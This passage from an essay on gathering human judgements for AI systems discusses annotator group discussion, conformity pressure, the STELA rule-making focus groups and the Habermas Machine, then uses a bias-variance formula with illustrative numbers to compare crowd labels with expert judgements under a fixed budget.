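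On the questions with known answers, discussion made workers more accurate. Telling them that others disagreed, without letting them talk, did not detectably improve accuracy, and neither did asking them to look again. Only about 25 workers tried each alternative, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Whether annotators should try to resolve a difference in preferences depends heavily on why they disagree. If two annotators differ over the debt question only because they assumed different things about the old car, a short conversation could settle it. But if one cares more about avoiding risk and the other about getting to work comfortably, pressing them to agree would remove a real difference from the data.

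Chen and Zhang (2023) try to separate these cases before any discussion. Their annotation tool measures how ambiguous an item is and how much annotators disagree about it. Groups discuss the items with more disagreement and write new guidelines, while the more ambiguous items get more context. For the debt question, telling annotators whether the car runs could make a discussion unnecessary.

### Pressure to agree

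People in a discussion may give way because they are outnumbered rather than because they have heard a better argument. Schaekermann and colleagues tested for this in their groups of three. The groups were about as likely to end with everyone accepting the original majority's answer as to reach any other outcome, and the researchers concluded that their method discouraged groupthink.

That conclusion is too strong. The other outcomes included groups that adopted the minority's answer and groups that never agreed. The test could therefore have given the same result even if the majority's answer prevailed in most cases where the group agreed. Workers also had a financial reason to agree, since the researchers offered a $0.50 bonus for each case only if the whole group chose the correct answer.

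In the experiment, groups whose members wrote similar amounts were also less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. Perhaps the person who wrote most was often the one who understood the rule and had to explain it. The groups chatted anonymously by text about questions with right answers, so this result offers little reassurance about spoken discussions of values, where a confident person can dominate without knowing anything the others don't.

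Workers also drop out of group work. Only 78% completed all four hourly stages, and the researchers had to exclude 110 of 418 groups because too few members, or the wrong ones, remained. If people who dislike arguing are more likely to leave, the final labels will reflect the views of those who enjoy it.

### Asking groups for rules instead of labels

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) used group discussions to produce rules for chatbots rather than labels. The researchers recruited 44 people in the United States for eight online focus groups, two each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Before meeting, participants read sample conversations with a chatbot, rated how appropriate they were and gave reasons. The researchers had picked borderline examples because conversations that were obviously fine or offensive would have given people little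 to discuss. A professional moderator then led each group in a 90-minute discussion. The researchers turned the discussions into a set of rules, which outside experts on the communities reviewed.

A rule can cover conversations that nobody in the group has seen, and participants can explain why a remark that sounds harmless to others is insulting to them. But the researchers decide how to turn an hour and a half of talk into rules, so the results depend partly on their judgement, whereas ordinary labels are combined by a formula. Bergman and colleagues also deliberately chose communities that developers had often overlooked, rather than a representative sample of the public. A developer could reasonably use the results to find harms it had missed, but not to estimate what most users want.

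The Habermas Machine lets a group deliberate without its members talking to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person in a group of about five wrote a private opinion. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then ranked the best candidates, wrote private criticisms of the winner, and ranked new statements that took the criticisms into account. Each question took about 15 minutes.

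Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time. They also preferred the revised statements to the original ones in roughly two-thirds of cases. People might value a revision simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another test in which some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that hadn't seen the criticisms. Participants still gave higher rankings to the statements that used their criticisms.

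Members' own positions moved closer together after using the machine, which didn't happen in groups that exchanged opinions directly. Everyone wrote in private, so nobody could talk over anyone else, but members could still have conformed. They could infer what the others were likely to accept from a statement designed to win the group's approval, and support for the majority position did grow. The revised statements included criticisms from the minority, but outside raters saw no difference between the machine and human mediators in how well they included the minority's view.

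These studies provide no evidence that the changes lasted. Tessler and colleagues asked about people's positions immediately before and after the session, so a person who moved towards the group's view might have moved back by the next morning. The STELA process also didn't include checking later whether participants still endorsed the rules. A follow-up survey after a few months would add little to the cost of studies like these. Without one, a view formed in discussion could be as much a constructed preference as one recorded with a quick click.

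The politics of voting age may also be a poor guide to how people would deliberate about chatbots, because many have no party or long-held position on chatbots to return to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation of any kind. A commentary in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* makes a different objection, that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. If people value being heard by one another, a well-written statement can't fully replace a conversation.

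Deliberation is also expensive. STELA paid each of its 44 participants $150, or $6,600 in total, not counting the cost of moderators and experts. The same money would buy 13,200 short labels at $0.50 each, but a simple formula shows why more labels aren't necessarily a better purchase.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much better one chatbot's advice is than another's, on average. If the judgements are independent, the expected squared error of the estimate is:

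error = bias² + variance / n

Here n is the number of judgements. Variance measures how much they scatter around their average, and bias is how far that average would be from the right value even with unlimited judgements. Collecting more judgements reduces the variance term but not the bias.

The values in this example are invented for illustration:

| | Short label | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
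| Price | $0.50 | $25 |
| Bias | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.49 |
| Number for $1,000 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Bias² | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |
| Variance / n | 0.0005 | 0.0123 |
| Error | 0.0905 | 0.0148 |

The 40 expert judgements have about a sixth of the error of the 2,000 short labels. Almost all of the short labels' error is bias, so spending another $1,000 on them would reduce their error only from 0.0905 to 0.0903. Spending that $1,000 on experts instead would reduce the expert error from 0.0148 to 0.0086.

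Short labels win when the budget is very small, because a handful of expert opinions is too noisy. With a budget of B dollars, the two methods are equally good when:

0.09 + 0.5/B = 0.0025 + 12.25/B

This gives B = 11.75 / 0.0875, or about $134, enough for 268 short labels or five expert judgements.

The better choice depends heavily on the bias of the short labels. If that bias were 0.10 instead of 0.30, their error at $1,000 would be 0.0105, lower than the experts', and they would remain the better choice up to about $1,570. A developer should therefore try to measure the bias before deciding, for example by having experts judge a sample of the items that crowd workers have labelled. In the MicroTalk experiment, ordinary voting behaved much like the short labels in the table, and its accuracy stopped rising at 65%.

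Even experts have to rate many segments to rank systems reliably. Freitag and colleagues estimated that closely reproducing their full ranking would take 951 marked segments per system for German and 3,720 for English. With a fixed 900 ratings, they got more accurate results from three consecutive sentences in each of many documents than from longer stretches of fewer documents. But they found this by resampling ratings from translators who had whole documents to judge. A translator hired to judge three sentences would still have to read the rest for context, and the calculation doesn't include that time.

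### Biased compared with what?

The formula assumes a right value exists. A drug dose has one, and experts are likely to be closer to it, but the assumption is weaker for translation. Freitag and colleagues treated the errors the professionals marked as the standard and found that other ratings fell short of it. A publisher might accept that standard, but a reader who just wants to follow the news may care less about errors that only a translator would notice.

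On a contested question, the choice of target can reverse the result. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the public wants a chatbot to give opinions on politics. Crowd workers may be closer to that target than specialists. If the two biases in the table are swapped and the prices, variances and formula stay the same, $1,000 of short labels gives an error of 0.003 and $1,000 of expert judgements gives 0.102.

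Group discussion makes it even harder to define what the labels should measure. Any change of opinion during a discussion is bias if the developer wants to know what people think now, but if the developer wants to know what they would think after hearing each other's reasons, the labels they gave beforehand are biased. Collecting more judgements cannot settle which of these the developer should want to know.
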